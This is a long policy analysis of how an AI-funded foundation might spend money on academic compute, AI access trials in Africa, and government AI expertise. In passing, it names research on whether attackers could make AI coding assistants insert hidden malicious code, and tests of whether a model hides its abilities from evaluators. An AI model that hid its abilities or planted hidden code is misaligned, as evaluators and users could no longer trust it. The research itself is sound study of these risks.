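Isambard-AI cost about $55,000 per GPU for the whole facility, so a facility with 10,000 GPUs would cost about $550 million. Running it would cost about $25 million a year, assuming each GPU uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and 60 staff cost $200,000 each a year.

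| Option | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Rent at $2 an hour | $175 million |
| Rent at $4 an hour | $350 million |
| Buy and use for three years | $208 million |
| Buy and use for five years | $135 million |

If renting costs $2 an hour, buying becomes cheaper after about 3.7 years of constant use. A foundation that rents can stop paying when researchers do not need the chips, but an owner pays for idle ones. Over five years, an owner saves money only if the machine is busy at least 77% of the time. Academic clusters may be that busy, because some of the researchers Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines.

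Buying also takes longer than renting. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* dates Isambard-AI's final design to early 2024 and its full operation to mid-2025. A foundation that expects the next two years to matter most should rent, even at a somewhat higher price. If it wants to support universities for a decade, it should own at least part of the capacity and budget for new chips about every five years.

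### What credits are worth

Companies count donated credits at their list price, but researchers may value them at much less. In 2024 a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, or about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. For a laboratory that would keep the machine busy, $650,000 of Amazon credits was therefore worth roughly a third of its face value, or somewhat more counting the savings on electricity and a technician's time. Credits would be worth much closer to their full value to a researcher who needs 100 GPUs for one week, because buying that many for such a short time would make no sense.

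Credits are worth less when they tie researchers to one supplier. Several NAIRR donors, including Cerebras and Groq, make unusual chips, and code written for those chips may need rewriting to run on other hardware. A researcher who depends on a company's credits has a reason to be less critical of that company's models. The company can also end its gift mid-project, even if a student has two years of a doctorate left.

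Credits require no construction, researchers can start using them quickly, and the supplier replaces the hardware. A foundation can keep most of these benefits by negotiating a bulk price with several suppliers and letting each researcher choose among them. To find out what a particular company's credits are worth, it could let applicants choose between $100,000 in credits and a smaller sum in cash, and vary the cash sum. The sum at which most applicants switch to cash is a fair estimate.

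### What the computing power produced

The programmes' reports describe useful projects, but the programmes chose the examples themselves. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that investigated whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which also uses NAIRR, will let outside researchers examine the internal computations of large models. Projects on Isambard-AI include language models for Welsh and Scottish Gaelic and a system that monitors a herd of 200 cows for early signs of illness.

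Citations are a broader but cruder measure. Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times as much GPU power ranked only 3.5 percentile points higher in citations than others on the same topic in the same year. Knowing a paper's GPU power barely helped them predict its citations. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by GPU power had at least 84% of the total power but at most 32% of the citations. The small advantage may not come from the chips, since well-funded laboratories also attract strong students and get more attention.

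If the relationship were causal, doubling a laboratory's computing power would add about one percentile point, whether it went from four GPUs to eight or from 400 to 800. A foundation would then do more good by giving small amounts to many groups than large amounts to a few. Chen and colleagues also found a more consistent link with the number of GPUs than with how new they were, which is weak evidence for buying a larger number of older chips.

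But these data leave out experiments that nobody ran for lack of chips, and such gaps can mislead a whole field. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text. Researchers first credited much of its success to one part of the training method, and it took three years for controlled experiments to show that this part mattered less than they had thought.

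Allocating some computing time by lottery would give better evidence of its effect. Startup Mag, a business news site, reports that one UK route to public computing sorts applications into three tiers and may choose at random among those in the middle. If the UK's research funder tracked the winners and losers of such a draw, it could measure what the GPU-hours added. A foundation could adopt the same rule at almost no cost.

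### Whether chips or people run short

Oversubscribed calls show that many researchers want more GPUs, but free computing doesn't reach everyone who could use it. From 2014 to 2023, about 71% of the users of national research computers were at R1 universities, the most research-intensive US category, partly because those universities employ many of the researchers. Allen and Taufer add that scientists elsewhere often have heavy teaching loads and little help with applications, so they are short of time too.

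A shortage of engineers also limits academic researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running large groups of GPUs takes specialists, whereas doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams. In 2025 NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center extra money so that each of 30 NAIRR projects could have a staff collaborator. OpenMined, a nonprofit that supplies privacy tools to NAIRR, reports in *Two Years In* that it likewise found in its first year that listing resources on a website was not enough.

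Going from four GPUs to 16 for a year costs about $210,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, roughly the cost of employing one engineer. A laboratory that already has skilled people should take the GPUs. A department where nobody has trained a model across several machines would gain more from the engineer, who can support ten laboratories. AI agents may ease the shortage of engineering skill, but teaching would still take up lecturers' time.

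The UK's largest awards on Isambard-AI provide GPU-hours but no money. A foundation could pay salaries for projects that public reviewers have already approved, so it would not need to review the proposals itself.

### Computing power for safety questions

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that public programmes give priority to research that companies are likely to neglect, including work on how large models function and how to make them safe. NAIRR initially did this, with the first call from its pilot emphasising "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". By January 2026, only one of its six focus areas mentioned interpretability, security and trust, alongside AI for scientific discovery. The priority areas for the largest awards on Isambard-AI include fusion, medicine and new materials, but not AI safety, although some safety researchers use the machine.

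General academic computing supports many kinds of science and trains students, and governments already pay for most of it. The UK has committed an extra £1 billion to expand its public capacity 20-fold, and a foundation's $50 million would add little to that. In the United States, the same amount could replace some of the money that Congress may cut, though it might also make the cut easier for legislators.

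The same $50 million would go much further if the foundation reserved it for safety research. At the MATS computing allowance of about $1,850 a week, 500 academic safety researchers would need about $48 million a year. That would rent about 2,750 GPUs year-round at $2 an hour, though some researchers would spend part of their allowance on using companies' models. The foundation therefore does not need 10,000 GPUs for this purpose unless it also wants to train large models.

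The foundation should pay for extra chips at Isambard-AI or rent them elsewhere, because the machine is already full. Reserving 2,750 of its existing GPUs would take up half the machine and push out medical and climate projects.

A separate pool of computing for safety research also gives applicants a reason to relabel ordinary projects as safety research. Reviewers can ask applicants which belief about a model's behaviour the result might change, and whether they have already applied to a general programme. A project that makes a model better at chemistry could go to NAIRR. A test of whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators should qualify for the pool, even if it needs several hundred GPUs for a month, because general programmes may not give it priority.

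## Access to AI in poorer countries and communities

To use AI, a nurse, farmer or schoolchild needs a phone or computer, an internet connection, and a model that helps with their task, but they don't have to own processors. Of the OpenAI Foundation's access programmes, only the weather and crop-disease forecasts for farmers are clearly meant for poorer countries.

### Four barriers

Price keeps fewer people from AI every year. Pupils in a six-week tutoring trial in Nigeria used a free version of Microsoft Copilot. The programme cost $48 per pupil, and a $20-a-month subscription would have added at least $30 to that. An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics cost 4 cents per patient to run. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so a foundation that buys subscriptions in bulk will often pay for something that users would soon have had for almost nothing. Heavy use, such as running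 AI agents all day, still costs far more than most people in poor countries can afford.

*Connection and power* are harder to improve with a grant. The Nigerian researchers picked schools that already had computer labs and connected them to the internet through routers and mobile signals. Pupils could use the chatbot in most sessions, but power cuts and lost connections were still common. A foundation can equip a school, but it cannot rebuild a national grid on $1 billion a year. It can instead reach people through equipment they already have, as the farmers' forecasts do through phone services.

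*Language data* is a good use for grants because companies earn little from small languages. A foundation can pay once for recordings and translated text, then publish them for every later model to train on, including fully open models such as Apertus. Models may also lack information about local diseases or the drugs a rural clinic stocks, because medical training data come mostly from rich countries' health systems.

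*Usefulness to the task* varies the most. *AI for Health*, which Coefficient Giving hired Rethink Priorities to write, lists 258 organisations that use AI in health and roughly estimates the cost-effectiveness of some of them. The estimates differ by more than a factor of 1,000. Of the 73 organisations most clearly using the newest kinds of model, only 25 were definitely active in low- and middle-income countries. A foundation can do a lot to make tools more useful by paying to adapt them and test them in the field. Three randomised trials in Africa show why the tests matter.

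### Tutoring in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school English programme that a World Bank team ran in nine public schools in Benin City, the capital of Edo State, in June and July 2024. The team invited first-year senior secondary pupils, who are usually about 15, and about half signed up. The team chose 657 of them at random for the programme and left 671 with their ordinary lessons only.

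Pupils worked in pairs, sharing a computer, for up to twelve 90-minute sessions. Each session began with a prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. Teachers walked around and kept the pairs on task. On average, pupils attended 72% of the sessions, or about 13 hours.

Pupils offered the programme scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the comparison group, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own end-of-year exam, which covered much more than the programme taught. The median effect in education trials in low- and middle-income countries is about 0.10 standard deviations.

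The trial has several weaknesses. Only 64% of the programme group and 50% of the comparison group took the final test, although the effect stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues recalculated it under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils. One school supplied a third of the participants, and without it the gain on the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, falls from 0.31 to 0.16. Other World Bank staff re-ran the analysis in December 2025 and confirmed the calculations (World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025)), but that cannot make up for the missing test scores.

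The comparison group also had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the extra hours with a teacher. De Simone and colleagues doubt this, because extra tuition in large groups usually achieves little. A second trial could settle the question by giving one group the same hours with a teacher and no AI.

Pupils with higher earlier marks and pupils from better-off homes gained more. Some of the poorest pupils had rarely or never used a computer before these sessions.

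De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. The projection assumes that the seventieth session would help as much as the first, which would be very unusual, so a foundation should not plan on gains that large.

Other trials suggest that programme design matters more than the model. The same paper cites a study in Ghana in which pupils used an AI maths tutor on a phone messaging app for an hour a week and improved by 0.36 standard deviations. In a trial in Türkiye, AI helped with mathematics at first but could harm learning when pupils relied on it too much.

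### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Most patients at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, rather than a doctor. Penda built AI Consult, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the notes as the officer types, comments on the diagnosis and treatment, and shows a red alert when it detects a serious mistake. The officer can ignore its advice.

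Penda's first results, from a study with OpenAI, were encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that in about 40,000 visits, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All the officers surveyed thought it had improved their care.

The randomised trial that followed did not show that patients recovered better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the trial estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the plausible range ran from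 13 fewer to one more, so the difference was not statistically significant.

Reviewers who read 2,000 sets of notes rated the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate more often when the officer had used AI. They checked 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The reviewers thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

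This suggests that training officers to recognise which alerts matter would help more than a better model alone. Penda's clinics already audit their officers' work regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than in a poorly run clinic, but a poorly run clinic may not have the electronic records that the tool needs.

A 14-day follow-up can also miss real benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credits the tool and says she would otherwise have sent the child home. Even untreated, such a defect might not cause trouble within two weeks. But one officer's account cannot show how often this happens, and detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

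A foundation could pay for a trial that large, but it should first check what others are funding. The Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome have put $60 million into locally led evaluations of AI tools for front-line health workers, according to the grants site Granted AI. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a further $200 million over four years in grants and technical support for health, education and economic mobility (AI the News That's Fit to Prompt, *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation Put $200M Behind AI for Global Health*, 2026).

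### Business advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

In the third trial, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave a random group of them an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4. The trial found both harm and benefit, but on average the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit.

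That average combines two opposite results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well may have gained more than 15%, while struggling owners did nearly 10% worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues explain that weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to reject them.

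Results for subgroups are less reliable than results for the whole sample, and 640 businesses is a small number for measuring profits, which vary a lot from month to month. Still, stronger participants also gained more in Nigeria, where teachers supervised every session. A foundation that wants to help the poorest users should expect to pay for some supervision and should check the results for weaker users separately, because an average can look acceptable while the people the grant was meant for lose money.

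### Comparison with cash and GiveWell's charities

GiveWell compares programmes with its original estimate of the good done by a dollar of cash from GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to very poor households. It requires grants to do at least 8 times as much good per dollar, and its 2025 grants averaged 16 times, according to Granted AI. But GiveWell now estimates that GiveDirectly's cash does three to four times as much good as it originally thought, according to the Center for Global Development's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*. GiveWell's average 2025 grant therefore does about four or five times as much good as cash.

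GiveWell reports in *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* and other recent posts that it directed $427 million in 2025 to programmes it expects to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 a life.

The Penda assistant could match this figure if its full cost is close to the 4 cents a patient spent on the model. At that price, $5,000 would cover 125,000 patients. Six of the 9,691 patients in the trial died. At that rate, about 77 of the 125,000 would die, and the assistant would need to prevent one of those deaths. But software, training and support add to the 4 cents, and the number of deaths the assistant must prevent rises in proportion to the full cost.

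| Full cost per patient | Patients covered by $5,000 | Share of deaths the tool must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.04 | 125,000 | 1% |
| $0.25 | 20,000 | 8% |
| $1.00 | 5,000 | 32% |

The calculation rests on only six deaths and ignores nonfatal illness. Still, it shows that the first thing to find out is what the whole system costs in an ordinary clinic. The trial also found that patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, nearly four times the cost of the model. If that holds up, the savings may cover the cost of the tool without a grant, but they go to whoever buys the medicine, while the clinic pays for the software.

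Comparing tutoring with cash requires converting test scores into money. De Simone and colleagues estimate benefits of $161 to $260 per dollar, assuming the English gain raises pupils' wages by 14% throughout a 40-year career. It is hard to believe that 13 hours of tutoring would do this. Even if only a tenth of the gain lasted, the programme would return $16 to $26 per dollar. CGD puts the return on "graduation" programmes, which give very poor families an asset such as livestock along with coaching and savings, at $1.30 to $4.30 per dollar in most settings. But those families are poorer, so each dollar does them more good, and their gains are measured rather than projected.

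Tutoring is better compared with other ways to teach. Teaching at the Right Level, which groups children by what they can already do instead of by age, costs less than $10 a child per year and has been tested in many trials. The Nigerian programme would cost $124 a pupil for a full year, although each extra pupil in the six-week version cost only about $9. CGD's *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education* reports that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have both looked at education and found the benefits too uncertain for major grants. A year-long trial with 10,000 Nigerian pupils would cost about $1.2 million at $124 each, which is little to pay to learn whether the first result was real.

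The OpenAI Foundation's farm forecasts are easier to compare with cash because both aim to raise incomes. In three recent pilots, 65% to 78% of GiveDirectly's budget reached recipients, according to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations* (2025). The forecasts cost 60 cents per farmer, and the same money spent on cash transfers would therefore deliver about 45 cents. If only one farmer in 20 acts on a forecast, that farmer must gain $9 to match the cash, or about $30 if cash is worth three to four times its face value. That seems achievable over three years. Text-message weather services have raised yields by as much as 66% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?*, though typical gains are probably much smaller.

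The business adviser compares badly with cash gifts. Its average effect was close to zero, and it seems to have made the weakest business owners poorer, which cash is unlikely to do.

### Unrestricted grants and subsidised products

The OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI company have each tried to widen access within the United States, in very different ways. The Foundation's People-First AI Fund gave nonprofits $50 million in unrestricted grants in 2026, averaging about $307,000 each. The recipients work in 35 states and Washington, D.C., on community services, the arts and local journalism.

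Some of them already have results that should outlast a grant. Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina used AI for office work that helped its partner schools double their income from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three times as many students received mental health services. The income should continue if the schools have learned how to make these claims. Dollar For, which the fund supported in its first round, has helped more than 47,000 patients get over $150 million of medical debt forgiven.

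These groups achieved much of this before the OpenAI Foundation's money arrived, so the figures show that it chose capable organisations, but they don't measure what its grants added. Other recipients are only starting to ask what AI could do for them. An unrestricted grant may lead to new skills, a better-run charity or another year of the same work, and the Foundation will have trouble telling which. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied to its first round, so it could compare the winners with those that narrowly missed out, as MATS could with its applicants.

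The fund also helps people who are much better off than those in the African trials. If an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, a dollar does about 45 times as much good for someone living on $3 a day as for someone earning $50,000 a year. The fund's users are often poor by American standards, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A foundation can still choose to spend at home for other reasons, such as helping communities that AI may disrupt, but it should state those reasons.

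OpenAI's programme is 20 times as large. In September 2026 it promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, along with training and technical support (The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026)). The offer goes first to water utilities, electricity grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

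The subsidy can do lasting good even if it ends, because repaired flaws stay repaired. But new flaws will appear, and by then the utility's staff will know OpenAI's tools better than any competitor's. If the subsidy has ended, the utility will have to pay full price, learn another product or go without. As with cloud credits, the $1 billion probably costs OpenAI less than its face value.

Small utilities may also have nobody free to repair the flaws that the tools find. A foundation could help them more by paying for an engineer shared among several utilities and letting that engineer choose the software. This would take cash, whereas the company can supply its own product cheaply. The company's offer makes most sense for a single thorough check of old systems, while a shared engineer is better suited to the years of maintenance that follow.

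### How much AI money should go to Africa

Forecasts of how much new philanthropy from AI wealth will reach Africa start from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, that this wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American giving. In Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa*, Ben Hyman assumes $50 billion a year. He guesses that half of the new donors care about global development and will give 30% of their donations to it. He expects two-thirds of that money, about $5 billion a year, to go to sub-Saharan Africa, which would nearly double private giving to the region. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, in what they call an optimistic case, assume that a third of the new money, or more than $12 billion a year, goes to global development.

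Hyman's fund hopes to attract some of this money, and his total depends heavily on one donor. Ransohoff's lower figure assumes that donors pay out 10% a year from $370 billion of assets. The OpenAI Foundation holds $220 billion of that, so it would have to give $22 billion a year, but it approved only about $1 billion in eight months of 2026. At that pace, and with everyone else giving 10%, the total would be about $16 billion a year, and Hyman's percentages would send $1.6 billion of it to Africa. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, is also wary of the forecasts because of the record of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth.

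The case for sending more money to sub-Saharan Africa is that extreme poverty is increasingly concentrated there, so a dollar goes further. The need has also grown. *AI billionaires could drive African aid surge* (Akwagyiram, 2026) cites a forecast in *The Lancet Global Health* that aid cuts will cause 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if they continue at the present rate.

African governments have worked to replace lost aid with their own health spending, and Akwagyiram, who edits Semafor's Africa coverage, worries that new donors could make them dependent again. More money may also not help where the state cannot use it. The president of the Democratic Republic of Congo recently said that delays and poor management had kept the country from using $8.3 billion that its partners had promised. One reader of Hyman's essay opposes permanent aid and would prefer trade and investment.

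One option is to let recipient governments set the priorities. CGD's *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* proposes giving $2.5 billion a year directly to the health budgets of six to ten committed low-income countries. Aid to each country would be capped at half of what its government spends on health, to keep donor money from replacing government spending. The author, who manages a network that would do some of the work, estimates that this would buy a year of healthy life for about $200 and acknowledges that bed nets are more cost-effective. He expects the health systems to last after the donors leave, which is plausible but much harder to measure than deliveries of nets.

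Philanthropic money from AI companies does not have to be spent on AI. Rethink Priorities argues that AI is best suited to problems such as disease, bad harvests and unreliable forecasts, and that weak institutions and a lack of industrial jobs may hold poor countries back more than these problems do. Automation could even eliminate the low-wage manufacturing that made other countries richer. Rethink Priorities recommends holding AI tools to the same standard of evidence as anything else and paying for the clinics, staff and equipment needed to use them.

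On present evidence, the OpenAI Foundation should fund larger tests of farm forecasts and supervised tutoring. Until these prove effective at that scale, it should give the rest of any money meant for the world's poorest people as cash or to GiveWell's charities. Its farm programme is only 9% of its published commitments, and part of that is for Asia, so it could give far more to Africa without first deciding how much AI the grants should include.

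## Building the capacity to govern AI

Foundations can pay for farm forecasts or safety research, but only governments can require companies to test their models. To do that well, governments need staff who understand the technology. Foundations help by paying experts to work in public offices, funding research centres that advise officials, and supporting public testing bodies and governments in poorer countries.

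### Fellows in public offices

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a US nonprofit pay the salary of an expert who works in Congress or a federal agency. The office directs the expert's work. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

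Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists Horizon's current terms. A standard fellow receives $130,000 in salary, $17,000 in place of benefits, and up to $6,000 for training and moving to Washington. The total of up to $153,000 a year leaves out Horizon's own costs, but it is less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for a staff-year at Resolution. Fellows train part-time for up to three months and then choose which offices to approach, and nearly all of them find a place.

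The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. TechCongress, an older programme, places technologists only in Congress. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports 130 placements, and 35 of those fellows (27%) later became full-time congressional staff. The five who became staff in 2025 work for two Republicans, one Democrat and two committees, on subjects such as export controls and cybersecurity.

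Other retention figures are higher because they include more kinds of job. TechCongress reports that over two-thirds of its fellows remain in the public sector. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time roles in "policy and government", a category that can include think tanks.

Some of these people would have gone into government anyway. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) followed 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. Like MATS, Horizon could estimate its effect by tracking the finalists it rejected.

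Horizon does not seem to be short of money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists about $30 million in gifts between 2022 and 2024. Horizon's expenses rose from $0.2 million to $5.2 million a year over its first three filings and totaled less than $10 million. Another large grant would therefore probably add few fellows in the next year or two.

Smaller forms of support may reach more people. Horizon's Career Accelerator gives part-time remote training and grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to work on AI policy. It had 45 participants in its second round and aims for 100 to 150 a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces a group of fellows whose projects include improving how the government evaluates AI models.

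### Research centres

Research centres answer officials' questions and train people who later take government jobs. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The founding director, Jason Matheny, left for the White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security, and then became head of the RAND Corporation. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend as Matheny saw fit.

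It is hard to tell how much difference the grants made. Matheny might have reached the White House without CSET, but CSET gave dozens of less prominent analysts their first years of work on AI policy. When Politico asked about CSET's independence, a spokesperson said it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

The field has become more crowded since then. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had opened within a few months, most of them with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. A foundation would now add less than CSET did by opening another centre with the same interests, and would add more by building capacity in state governments or on subjects such as employment law.

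### Testing bodies and poorer countries

Public testing bodies are harder to fund directly, because US agencies generally need permission from Congress to accept gifts. A foundation can instead pay for tools these bodies will use, as Founders Pledge did for the EU's AI Office. It can also lend them researchers, because the 1970 law also covers federal testing bodies.

Philanthropy can also weaken a testing body by drawing away its staff. The grant to Resolution may have been good, but some of the expertise it paid for came from UK AISI.

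None of the OpenAI Foundation's published commitments is mainly meant to help poorer countries govern AI. But its farm grants go partly through governments, and a ministry that relies on AI forecasts needs someone who can check their accuracy and compare suppliers. At Horizon's cost per person, two such advisers in each of 50 ministries would cost about $15 million a year. Hiring locally would cost much less.

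### The economics course for judges

The best evidence that philanthropy can change official decisions comes from the US courts. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne started a two-week economics course for federal judges. Foundations and companies paid for it, including stays at a beachside hotel, where judges could bring their families. Manne recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each, and all of them gave it. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

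*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) linked the attendance records to about 200,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences. The main analysis leaves out judges who never attended, because they differed from attendees even before the course. It compares each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years.

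The comparison is fairly convincing because judges had limited control over which year they took the course. It admitted them in the order they applied, and for about a decade it had more applicants than places. Courts also assign cases roughly at random, so judges who had taken the course received similar cases to those who had not.

| Outcome after the course | Estimated change | Main weakness |
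|---|---|---|
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 to 17 percentage points more | Some judges may already have been moving that way |
| Conservative votes in a hand-checked sample of economic cases | 5 to 30 points more | Covers only 5% of cases |
| Prison sentences for convicted defendants | 6 points more | Clear only for the first two years |
| Economic language in written opinions | 0.3 standard deviations more | Fades in the long run |
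| Votes in antitrust cases | No clear change | About 100 cases |

The agency result in Ash and colleagues' study (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2026) is the most relevant to AI policy and has the most worrying flaw. In the main analysis, judges were already voting against the agencies more often in the three years before they attended. This trend disappears in several other versions of the analysis, including one that accounts for how many colleagues had attended, but Ash and colleagues could not rule out that some judges signed up because their views were changing. The results on agencies and language also disappear when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases.

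Even the lowest estimate is large for two weeks of teaching. Before the course, judges cast conservative votes in 46% of the hand-checked economic cases. A 5-point rise means the course changed about 9% of the remaining votes (5 ÷ 54). By the same measure, earlier research found that Fox News shifted to Republicans 11.6% of the votes it could have shifted. Ash and colleagues calculate that the course could explain a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

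Manne had raised money for the course from companies by stressing antitrust. The study finds no clear effect on antitrust rulings, though it had few cases to examine. Judges did impose more prison sentences after attending, although the course barely covered sentencing. For drug crimes the increase was smaller and not statistically significant, perhaps because Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, always opened with the legalisation of recreational drugs.

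The lecturers included liberal economists such as Paul Samuelson, and everything they taught was mainstream economics. But George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that Manne gave the liberals topics far from their own subjects. The judges heard accurate lectures and still moved in a conservative direction, probably because of which subjects the organisers chose and who taught them. An AI foundation that paid for a course for regulators could shift their views in the same way, even if everything in the course were accurate. It should let people who disagree with it choose part of the content.

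Shorter programmes have also changed decisions. Ash and colleagues cite a study in which, after a finance course, utility regulators set prices more in line with standard financial theory. In a randomised experiment covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, mayors who learned the results of policy research changed their beliefs and then their policies. This result is encouraging for work in poorer countries, where a foundation could give officials the results of trials like those in Nigeria and Kenya before they buy an AI product.

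### Whether funded fellows buy influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow who dealt with AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers.

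Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to human extinction and away from bias, misinformation and weak privacy protections. She also thought licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Both companies had financial links to Open Philanthropy or its main donor. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman and former chair of the board of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

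Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme has no policy goals, does not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and does not send them to particular offices. But a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it also valued ideological diversity. Several congressional offices stressed that their own senior staff supervised the fellows.

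The two sides also disagreed about whom licensing would help. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources, not start-ups. This is true of start-ups that build small models. But a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI would need the same licence and have far less money to pay for it, so Raji's concern applies to the few companies that might challenge the leaders.

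Fortune (2023) went too far in calling the influence covert, because Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. The criticism of Horizon's funding is stronger. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings compiled by Grantable show that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave about $12 million of the $30 million that Horizon received between 2022 and 2024. Most of the rest came through organisations such as the National Philanthropic Trust, which pass on money for donors they need not name.

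The judges study supports the critics on one point. Honest experts can move officials' decisions, and the direction depends on who chose the experts. Zwetsloot's best answer is that offices need their own specialists "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying". Both sides accepted that Congress lacked technical staff. An office without a fellow would still get advice on AI, much of it from the companies.

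TechCongress addresses part of the criticism by taking no money from companies and limiting each funder to 20% of its budget. A foundation could also pay for fellows with expertise in civil rights or employment law, and let the groups criticising Horizon help choose them. The OpenAI Foundation would face a stronger version of the objection than Open Philanthropy did, because its fellows would work on laws that could change the value of its assets.

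### When the main funder leaves

Policy groups that depend on one foundation can lose most of their income if its board changes its mind. The MacArthur Foundation began funding work on nuclear weapons in 1984 and made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. It estimates that it supplied about 45% of the philanthropic money for nongovernmental groups in the field, and in 2021 it announced that it would end this funding.

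MacArthur phased out its nuclear funding gradually. It gave about $100 million between 2015 and 2020, or some $17 million a year, then roughly $30 million more over three final years. About $13 million of that $30 million was flexible support for ten organisations that the rest of the field relied on. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) found that nearly half of the ten had secured some replacement money, but most still doubted that they could carry on as before.

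Smaller and newer participants had less protection. Tierney, the director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told supporters that it had lost its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year. Some grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had used $5.5 million of its final grants to bring new people into the field.

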